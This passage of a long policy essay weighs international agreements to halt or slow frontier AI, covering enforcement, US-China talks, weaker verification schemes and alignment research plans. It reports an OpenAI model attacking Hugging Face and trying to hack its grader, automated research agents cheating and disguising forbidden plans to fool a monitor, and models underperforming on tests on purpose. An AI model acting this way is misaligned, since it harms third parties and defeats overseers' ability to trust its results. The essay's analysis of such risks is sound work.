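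Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states decommissioned their chips and the factories that make them. They would still let states keep the chips because people would lose a great deal by giving up today's AI models, and they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough to stop rogue states. That optimism is more plausible for a small country than for the US or China, which would have the most chips and the least to fear from enforcement. A long halt between those two would probably also need limits on how many chips either could quickly use for one training run.

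### Export denial, sanctions, sabotage and force

The mildest response to a violation is to stop selling the violator chips, chipmaking equipment and access to foreign data centres. Such a ban limits how far a project can grow but doesn't affect the hardware it already has, so it is better suited to preventing a project than to stopping one. It could work for years against most countries because the supply chain is so hard to copy. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent guessed that even China was "probably many years behind" in building its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

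Wider economic sanctions and visa bans come next. MIRI cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and faced crippling sanctions from most of the world. But it tested its first bomb in 2006, three years after announcing its withdrawal, and still has nuclear weapons. The sanctions may have deterred other countries from copying it, but the example is discouraging for an agreement that must not fail even once. Hufbauer and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, examined 204 cases since the First World War and judged about a third of them at least partly successful.

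Sanctions would be especially awkward against either of the two leading members. China can retaliate by withholding minerals that American industry needs. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the US tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026. If the US or China committed a violation, the more realistic penalty would be for the other to resume its own project. In the game, that lowers the violator's payoff from 3 to 1, a penalty of 2. For this penalty to be enough, the chance of stopping the violation in time would have to be at least one third if G were 1, and at least 83% if G were 10.

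Sabotage can work faster. Around 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the US and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed. Saboteurs might damage a data centre's cooling or power supply, or corrupt a training run so that the developers waste weeks on a faulty model. But Iran replaced its centrifuges fairly quickly, and a developer with backups of its model could resume training on other chips. Sabotage therefore causes a longer delay if export controls prevent the developer from replacing damaged equipment.

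Military force is the last resort. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under the MIRI draft, "protective actions" escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware, which the coalition could destroy in extreme cases. These measures would apply to members, former members and countries that never joined.

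States have bombed nuclear facilities, with mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then expanded a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A large data centre is easy to hit and costs billions of dollars to replace. Trained models and knowledge are harder to destroy because copies can be kept anywhere, so a state would have to attack before the dangerous model existed, when the evidence against the violator would be least certain.

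Harsher responses to a violation require a more powerful coalition and a weaker violator. The US and China together could probably stop a small country with export controls and, if necessary, sabotage, but neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Enforcement is therefore most credible against the countries least likely to build superintelligence, at least while the leading projects remain in the US and China.

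### Deterrence without an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the great powers deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They would have reason to do so whether they expected the state to control its superintelligence or to lose control of it.

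The threatened measures range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, eventually, strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in roughly this position because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they want governments to spell out the steps of escalation, build large data centres away from cities, and be more open about their projects. This approach doesn't strictly require a treaty. It doesn't require a general halt either, since development could continue as long as nobody threatened to pull decisively ahead.

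*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, criticises the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas under MAIM it threatens a preventive attack, which might fail, on a project whose progress outsiders may misjudge. A government that expected sabotage would also have reason to hide its data centres, spread them out or speed up its work.

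In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that the threat would be reliable. One difficulty is that AI capability tends to increase gradually, so it is hard to say when an ordinary commercial project becomes a bid for dominance. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs changes, including clearer red lines, to meet the conditions for successful deterrence.

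Deterrence under MAIM can work even if the limits are somewhat vague. A government that does not know exactly what level of AI development would provoke an attack might stay well below it, and a project with thousands of employees would be hard to keep secret. But uncertainty could also lead one side to attack a project that the other considers harmless. An agreement with a compute threshold would give both sides the same definition of a violation, and inspections would let a government prove that it had complied. MAIM therefore still requires monitoring, either by spies gathering the same information or by inspections added to make the threat less dangerous.

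### War and the power of the council

Enforcement might cause the war that an agreement is supposed to make less likely. MIRI acknowledges that partial adoption would require increasingly invasive and destabilising countermeasures. It also says that if members discover a forbidden project and are not sure they can stop it, those with enough chips may abandon the agreement and join the race. A false alarm could have the same effect, or provoke an attack on a data centre that was doing permitted work.

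Supporters of a halt reply that an unrestricted race could also lead to war. Scher and colleagues say advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and give states a reason to strike first. They propose using force only after milder measures have failed, and they expect the prospect of enforcement to prevent most violations. Whether this justifies threatening force depends on how dangerous one thinks superintelligence is. Someone confident that it would kill everyone could accept a considerable risk of war to prevent it, but if the chance is only 1%, a threat against a nuclear power is much harder to justify, particularly when the evidence of a violation might be wrong.

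The other worry is that the enforcers might misuse their power. The MIRI draft's Executive Council, whose two members are the US and China, would supervise most of the world's AI chips, decide which research is legal and approve action against other countries. Because the council decides by consensus, neither member could use it against the other. But the two could agree to treat their own violations leniently while enforcing the rules strictly elsewhere, and no other country could vote them down.

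Scher and colleagues reply that decision-making should reflect who actually has power over AI, and that a small council can change the rules faster. The council can admit other states later. The fifteen seats and majority votes in the earlier treaty text would spread power more widely but might slow the response when breakout time is short. Without an agreement, power could also become very concentrated if one company or government built superintelligence first and kept control of it. That risk is a good reason to compare the council with the likely alternatives, but it does not justify giving the council powers without courts, outside audits or an expiry date.

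China may not want a two-state council either. When asked in September 2026 whether China's AI dialogue with the US was a sufficient framework for global governance, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### US–China diplomacy in late 2026

American and Chinese officials have started to discuss AI risks, but they are a long way from negotiating a halt. On 20 September 2026 Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.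 China's commerce ministry called the exchange the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Later that week Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. VOA reported that the channel was not yet operational by mid-November and that the two governments still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

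The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said that he and Xi saw minimal guardrails on AI as a good thing. When a reporter asked what he meant by minimal, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), which relays Reuters.

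News coverage of the summit mentions no separate working session of the AI dialogue in November, though officials may have held one without publicity. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are likely to take up much of their time.

Chips remain the main obstacle to an agreement between the US and China. The US announced its new limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The MIRI draft would require the two countries to run such controls together. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research centre in Washington, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to allow talks. If he is right, progress may depend on the US feeling secure in its lead, even though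 a halt would require it to stop extending that lead.

Researchers have gone further than the officials. On 24 November, 12 authors, including Chinese and American scholars, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the two governments could turn general commitments into claims that inspectors can check. The paper discusses verification through oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. They could begin that work without first agreeing on a limit. Shih and colleagues caution that some methods are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with the authorities and companies involved.

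## Agreements that would need less monitoring

Most of the measures described so far are meant to stop nearly all progress towards superintelligence, in every country, for decades. Governments could instead agree to notify each other of incidents, declare large training runs in advance, test models before wide release, or slow development for a few years. These weaker agreements can survive some cheating that would ruin a long halt, so they may need less monitoring.

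### Reporting incidents

The US and China are setting up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. The channel imposes no restrictions, so neither government needs to count chips, examine workloads or limit research. The main violation would be concealing an incident, so each government only has to trust the other to report them.

Concealment is hard to detect, though, unless an incident has outside victims. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI model hacked another company, Hugging Face, which could raise the alarm itself. An accident inside a military laboratory might never become known. Nuclear accidents are harder to hide. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the fallout. Later that year, states signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that does not provide for inspections. An AI channel could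 also work without inspections, as long as nobody treats silence as proof that nothing has happened.

### Declaring large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) examines a "reciprocal warning" agreement between the US and China. Both countries would declare every training run above a set amount of compute before it started, and they would forbid undeclared or unmonitored runs above that threshold. Both could keep building larger models. In return for some disclosure, each would be less likely to face a sudden advance by the other, or to start an expensive emergency programme because it feared one.

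National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if they did not match. Daley assumes that both governments want such a bargain. If the leading country expected a small lead to become permanent, it would have little reason to warn its rival.

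The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a simpler version. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check for this notice before granting access. The board considers this technically feasible. However, the checks would miss governments and companies that own their chips, and developers could rent from a country outside the system. The board suggests starting with self-reporting and audit trails, because verification built into chips would take a few years to develop and deploy widely enough. Experts disagree about whether chip-based verification could work between rival states, with views ranging from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

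The number of chips inspectors must find depends mainly on the reporting threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) applies reporting to runs larger than any yet carried out, a threshold it sets at 10^26 FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need almost eight years for such a run, so inspectors could concentrate on sites large enough for satellites to find. They would still need to check workloads there, because a developer could understate the size of a run or leave it out of its records.

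Better algorithms would weaken this agreement too, since a training run just below the threshold would produce a more capable model each year. States could lower the threshold or accept fewer warnings. They would have no reason to restrict research, because the agreement allows them to build better models.

### Testing models before release

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that permits development above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, the organisation behind the proposal, says the treaty should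 ideally cover both military and civilian models and would need the US and China to join to be effective.

Public releases are easy to monitor because a company cannot sell a model to millions of people in secret. Inspectors would mainly have to confirm that the released model is the one they tested, which they could do by comparing hashes. Governments can already delay a release. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it.

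Interpreting the tests is harder. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt can alter a model's score and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. The UK's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails at a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Failure is weaker evidence of safety, however, if a model recognises the test and underperforms on purpose.

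Righetti therefore suggests designing tests that would clearly persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. If nobody knew how to provide it, their rule would turn a testing agreement into a near halt.

Testing before release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one that attacked Hugging Face. The proposed treaty would cover them because it regulates development, but inspectors would then have to find every training run above the threshold or place evaluators inside the companies. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals that regulate models above thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen H100s reach the lowest threshold in less than two days, so a testing agreement that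 used it would need to count chips almost as completely as a halt would. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s.

Companies might start limiting AI development without a treaty. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses some of its work, and other developers pause theirs while they investigate. The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors.

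### Slowing development for a few years

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems able to automate AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories want to prepare for a slowdown and are not calling for one now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it.

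According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), none of the companies can risk slowing down alone. thezvi thinks an agreement could begin with just the US and China. Nate Soares of MIRI calls the letter too soft and doubts that the security measures and oversight it mentions would help once AI systems began to improve themselves.

The signatories do not say how a slowdown would work. One possibility is to stop the largest training runs from growing and leave research alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, which is a factor of 4 a year. If better methods add another factor of 3, the two together are worth a factor of 12. With run sizes frozen, only the factor of 3 would remain, and developers would need

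ln(12) / ln(3) ≈ 2.3 years

to make the gains they now make in one. If algorithms improve 6-fold a year, the same gains would take about 1.8 years, and at 60-fold about 1.3 years. This assumes that capability depends only on the product of the two factors and that the freeze doesn't affect research. Even so, it suggests that states could slow AI considerably without banning any research, unless the highest estimates of algorithmic progress are right.

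A short agreement also makes small hidden sites less important. The system in the earlier example needs 10^26 FLOP to train today. At the lowest main estimate of algorithmic progress, a site with 1,000 H100s would still need more than ten months to train it two years from now. After ten years, 16 H100s could train it in about three days.

But the letter is mainly about automated research, which companies could do with models they have already trained, so a limit on training wouldn't cover it. To control the pace of that work, inspectors would have to examine inference as well as training. In this respect, a slowdown could need more intrusive monitoring than the MIRI draft, which leaves most inference unrestricted.

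The most detailed plan for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country lets the other see all its AI research, which the forum post *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the heart of the plan. This would let the two governments agree on rules as new methods appeared, but it would require extensive access to laboratories. Another forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains how to make computing visible to governments but not how they would decide what to allow.

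### What each aim requires

| Aim | What others must verify | Violation that matters | Full count of chips? | Monitoring of workloads? | Restrictions on research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify each other of incidents | Serious incidents are reported | One concealed serious incident | No | No | No |
| Declare large training runs in advance | No large run goes undeclared | One undeclared run, for example above 10^26 FLOP | No, only large sites | Yes, at large sites | No |
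| Test models before wide deployment | The released model is the tested one | One untested model in wide use | No, unless the rules cover internal models and the threshold is low | Only if the rules cover internal models | No |
| Slow development for a limited time | Nobody exceeds the agreed pace | A secret project that could overtake the others | Large sites at first, smaller ones each year | Yes, including inference if AI systems do research | Not at first, probably some if it lasts for years |
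| Halt development for decades | Nobody makes significant progress anywhere | One project that could eventually build superintelligence | Yes, down to small clusters | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes fairly high thresholds for the weaker agreements. It also assumes that the parties are rivals, since close allies might accept each other's word about more of their commitments.

Only the long halt needs all three kinds of control from the start. Weaker agreements need less control because they are meant to achieve less. A government that has received a warning still has to decide how to respond, and a testing agreement may not prevent harm that a model causes before its release. Scher and colleagues think a pause of, say, five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current race, but they doubt it would be long enough to solve alignment. Someone who shares that view will see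 the reduced need for monitoring as a poor reason to choose a weaker agreement.

### Whether slowing AI takes as much as halting it

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that slowing AI, or steering it (for example, by requiring certain safety techniques), would take largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A government cannot enforce rules on training unless it can see what developers in its territory are training. It also needs to know that its rivals are following similar rules, or it might fall behind by restraining itself. He makes an exception for governments willing to accept considerably less assurance, and therefore less safety. They could hold companies legally liable for harm, or rely on companies' reports of their own safety tests.

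He is right that the same kinds of tools appear in several rows of the table. A state that had built a register of large data centres and a way to check their workloads for a warning agreement could use both for a halt. But a halt would require monitoring many more sites. By the estimates cited earlier, the world has between 335 and 1,325 known data centres that draw about 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The smaller sites hardly matter for an agreement to declare runs above 10^26 FLOP, but even one with 100 H100s could be used to break the MIRI draft's training ban within a year.

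The argument is weakest for research. Barnett expects governments to need some research restrictions if they want to restrain progress for more than a few months. They would need them to keep capabilities below a fixed level. But if they only want to slow progress, they can tolerate some improvement in algorithms. Freezing the size of training runs might more than halve the pace of progress, according to the lowest of the main estimates.

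Accepting less assurance may also be more reasonable than his exception suggests. In the game from the previous section, a lower chance of stopping violations is enough if the violator has less to gain. A government that hides one training run under a warning agreement might gain a few months' lead, which is worth much less than being the only country with superintelligence. But if it believed a few months could decide the race, even a warning agreement would need nearly as much assurance as a halt.

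Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on making advanced AI chips. Rivals could check compliance by watching a few dozen factories. They think the moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without restricting research or controlling existing chips. But it would also stop the production of chips for permitted uses. The plan assumes that the hardware needed for dangerous AI does not exist yet, which is less certain now that the world has more than 20 million frontier chips.

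### Building the tools before deciding to use them

Even a government that doesn't want a halt might want the option to join one later. Barnett lists 15 developments that could remove that option. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new approaches to AI, and the creation, public release or autonomous spread of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates six others, including the spread of chips to untracked owners, as difficult to reverse.

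A developer that trained a dangerous model would normally have made many copies of it during training, on many chips. Even if the developer deleted them all, it could not prove this to a rival government. States would then have to monitor anyone who could be running the model, instead of just those who could train it.

Barnett adds that nobody knows where these points of no return lie. A government might discover only afterwards that too many chips had spread or that a model was dangerous. He therefore recommends acting early by tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chip use, requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, and talking to China. None of these steps would stop AI development, and he expects their immediate downsides to be relatively small.

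In response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy research group, similarly recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and to draw up guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Harack and colleagues also argue that research on verification now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. Such preparation is easier to defend than a halt because it doesn't require certainty about the danger.

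Scher and colleagues sketch a path from such preparations to their full agreement, which they present as a hypothetical scenario:

1. The US and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure communication channels, tell each other each year about their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give notice of large training runs.
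3. They negotiate the limits of the full agreement and test methods of checking chip use.
4. They put the agreement into force.
5. The world works on alignment and on other problems, such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. Once it has solved them, it builds superintelligence safely.

The second stage is close to Daley's warning agreement. The early stages would be worthwhile even if the later ones never happened. The step from the third stage to the fourth is very large, with no period of looser training limits in which governments could learn how well inspections work before relying on them for a near-complete halt. A time-limited slowdown could provide that period, though the MIRI researchers would worry about how much capabilities improved in the meantime.

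### The risk of wider use

Preparing these tools is risky because a government may use them for purposes other than the intended one. Some opponents of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter called even the preparation of a deal "international tyranny", according to thezvi, who gives the objection little weight. Some supporters have a related concern. One OpenAI employee who signed the letter promised to fight any system of "endless unachievable gates".

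The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may have been justified, but it shows that officials can use existing powers beyond their main purpose. Export controls mainly serve to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals, yet complying with them took both AI models entirely out of use for several weeks, without any new law made for AI.

Some of Barnett's own recommendations would create stronger powers over who can use chips. He suggests that new chips should work only while they are securely reporting their location, because an owner could otherwise switch the reporting off. Whoever controlled that system might be able to disable a company's chips, or a whole country's, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. He also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud providers instead. Inspectors would have fewer sites to watch, but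 universities and small companies would depend more on a few large firms.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI, but argue that limited oversight now could prevent a much more intrusive system later, when dangerous models exist. Scher and colleagues add that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. They suggest multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency as safeguards against abuse.

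These replies justify some preparations better than others. Research on verification gives nobody control over anyone's chips, and a government could keep a register of large data centres under a law that expires unless legislators renew it. A remote lock built into millions of chips would be much harder to remove, because it would stay in the hardware after the law expired.

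## Pursuing alignment research without enforced limits

Some people who want alignment solved would rather not build monitoring tools. They either expect that governments will never agree on limits or think enforcement could do more harm than the AI it was meant to control. They would expand alignment research, speed it up with AI, or rely on developers to slow down, keep dangerous results private and put defensive technology first. None of these proposals requires tracking chips, but each depends on different assumptions about the technology and how competing companies behave.

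### Research at the present pace

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that alignment researchers need capable models to work on. People rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they have to watch what it does, correct it and try again. A pause would leave researchers testing ideas on old models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 or weaker. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI system to study and worked mostly on theory. Belrose thinks this theory achieved very little and that some of it misled the field.

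The approach works only if each generation of models is modestly more capable than the last, so that developers can notice and fix failures before a model can do irreparable harm. Belrose expects gradual progress because extra training compute brings diminishing returns. Developers can also read and change every parameter of a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training adjusts all the parameters towards the desired behaviour, so Belrose thinks it would almost surely weaken any secret plan to harm people.

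Scher and colleagues are much less confident. Developers can see a model's parameters, but they can't say with any certainty why it made a choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training. They have also failed to solve easier problems, such as keeping users from tricking leading models into giving forbidden answers and keeping reasoning models from cheating on tasks. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so powerful that nobody could recover from a mistake.

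Belrose replies that tricking a model shows that it lacks robustness, not alignment, since people can also manipulate a well-meaning human. In the post's comments, Belrose adds that good behaviour in language models seems to carry over well to new situations. One commenter objects that current methods could not distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in conditions like its training.

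The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. OpenAI had full access to its models' parameters, yet its agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. But nobody was hurt, and developers learned about a kind of failure that GPT-4 was too weak to produce.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, for much the same reason Belrose gives. The models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could not learn much from them about the dangers of later models. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, Belrose's argument about feedback is weaker now than it was in 2023, because researchers would have far better models to study during a pause.

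Belrose also worries that when a pause ended, capabilities might jump too quickly for anyone to correct failures. If chips kept improving at their earlier rate, with price-performance doubling every two and a half years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all the extra computing as soon as governments lifted the pause. The MIRI draft would reduce this surplus by restricting research on better chips, but a pause by a few companies or one country would not reduce it.

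Such a partial pause could also drive the least careful researchers to countries without one. Belrose opposes a worldwide pause too, because the institutions enforcing it might become a permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, adds that a temporary ban can become permanent. (He is not the Barnett of MIRI cited in earlier sections.) Governments have turned some moratoria into indefinite bans, although the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research ended quickly. Barnett considers an indefinite pause substantially worse than a brief one.

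Someone could accept all these drawbacks and still doubt that researchers will solve alignment in time at the present pace. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

### Having AI systems do the research

AI systems might finish alignment research sooner. In the usual version of this plan, a developer with a lead over its rivals temporarily stops improving its models and uses them for alignment research. The plan requires models that are good enough to do the research but not yet dangerous, people who can recognise a sound result, and a developer willing to use its lead this way.

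In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well current AI systems can reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open-weight model.

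Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one H200 chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on several safety tests without showing the agent the questions. The agents could read one another's results before trying again. A method failed if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

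The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed. For the best methods, it ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. These methods also improved results on a test the agents had never been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing how they performed, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck will have raised it. The 28 researchers may also not have been the strongest in the field.

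Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. A similar chart in the paper compares the AI's best ideas with the average human idea, which makes the difference look larger than comparing best with best would. The AI has a clearer advantage in cost, since an agent costs about $4 an hour to run and Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour.

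A second experiment came closer to what the plan requires, a model aligning a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 training examples, while Anthropic's full alignment training, which produced the released version, closed 72%. However, the early version had already received some of that training, and the test covered only the ten failures in the study.

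The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring program confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a test into the training data, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing program would approve it. None of the reported results came from these attempts, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the count includes only the cheating that was detected. Anthropic researchers also reported on the company's *Alignment Science Blog* that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A developer in a hurry would probably use large teams.

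The larger difficulty is that the agents always had a score they could use to check whether a fix worked, whereas nobody has a test that reliably shows whether a very capable model would betray its developers once it could get away with it. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and others, who argue that automated researchers are dangerous on such problems because flawed human judgement would let their errors through.

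The experiments are also relevant to Belrose's worry that limits would hold back alignment research. At 40% utilisation, half an hour on an H200, which is about as fast as an H100, is roughly 7 × 10^17 FLOP. If each of the 1,601 methods took half an hour, training them all took a little over 10^21 FLOP, about a ninth of what the MIRI draft lets anyone use for a single run without reporting it. The draft's limits on computing would hardly have affected the main experiments, but its restrictions on research might have, because some of the agents' training methods could also make models more capable.

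#### How much research fits into a lead

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and its AI systems do research ten times as fast as people. If it spends the whole lead on alignment, it gets 0.5 × 10 = 5 years of research.

But a large training run takes just as long whoever designed it, and researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. If a training run takes two months, a developer can fit only three in a row into six months, however many copies of its AI it runs. The effect of such delays follows a formula known as Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs on more processors:

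years of research = L / (s + (1 − s)/k)

L is the lead in years, k is how many times faster the AI works, and s is the share of the work that still takes as long as before.

| Share of work that cannot go faster | 6-month lead, 10 times speed | 6-month lead, 100 times speed | 3-month lead, 10 times speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 years | 50 years | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 1.3 years |
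| 20% | 1.8 years | 2.4 years | 0.9 years |
| 50% | 0.9 years | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |

If a fifth of the work cannot go faster, the five years shrink to less than two, and making the AI another ten times faster adds only about seven months. Nobody knows how much of alignment research cannot go faster. Chen and colleagues expect that share to grow, because some failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and researchers may need many such runs to study them. They fear that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

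A six-month lead may also be optimistic. Amodei has said that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A rival that stole the leader's model could catch up immediately.

#### MIRI's objection and Greenblatt's plans

MIRI's researchers doubt that the plan could work even with a long lead. They think that an AI system able to solve the hard parts of alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that a weaker one could not solve them. People would also have to judge the system's proposals without knowing how to align advanced AI themselves.

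Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, is more hopeful about the range in between. He and his colleagues work on AI control, meaning monitoring and restrictions designed to hold even if a model tries to get round them. Developers could test these measures by having another model attempt sabotage. If the measures work on systems somewhat more capable than today's, developers could get useful research out of a model they do not trust, though they would still need a way to tell whether the research was right.

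In 2025 Greenblatt described four plans for different amounts of political will:

- Plan A: a strong international agreement slows development for perhaps ten years, with heavy spending on safety and security.
- Plan B: the US government makes extending the lead of American companies a top security priority, which leaves one to three years for safety work.
- Plan C: governments do little, but the leading company is willing to spend much of a lead of two to nine months on safety.
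- Plan D: the leading company does not take the danger very seriously, but 10 to 30 of its employees do.

Only the last two plans need no government action. Suppose a company under Plan C can do four-fifths of its research ten times faster, while the rest stays at its old pace. By the formula above, a nine-month lead would give it about 2.7 years' worth of research, and a two-month lead about seven months' worth. The employees in Plan D have no lead to use and must rely on measures that take few resources and that their company will accept.

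Plan A does need an enforced agreement, but unlike MIRI's halt, it would let developers keep building more capable models, as long as they could control them, and use those models for research. People who prefer Plan A to a halt doubt that any agreement would last for decades, so they want to do as much safety research as they can while one holds. MIRI's researchers think the more capable models would themselves be the danger.

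### Pacing by the developers themselves

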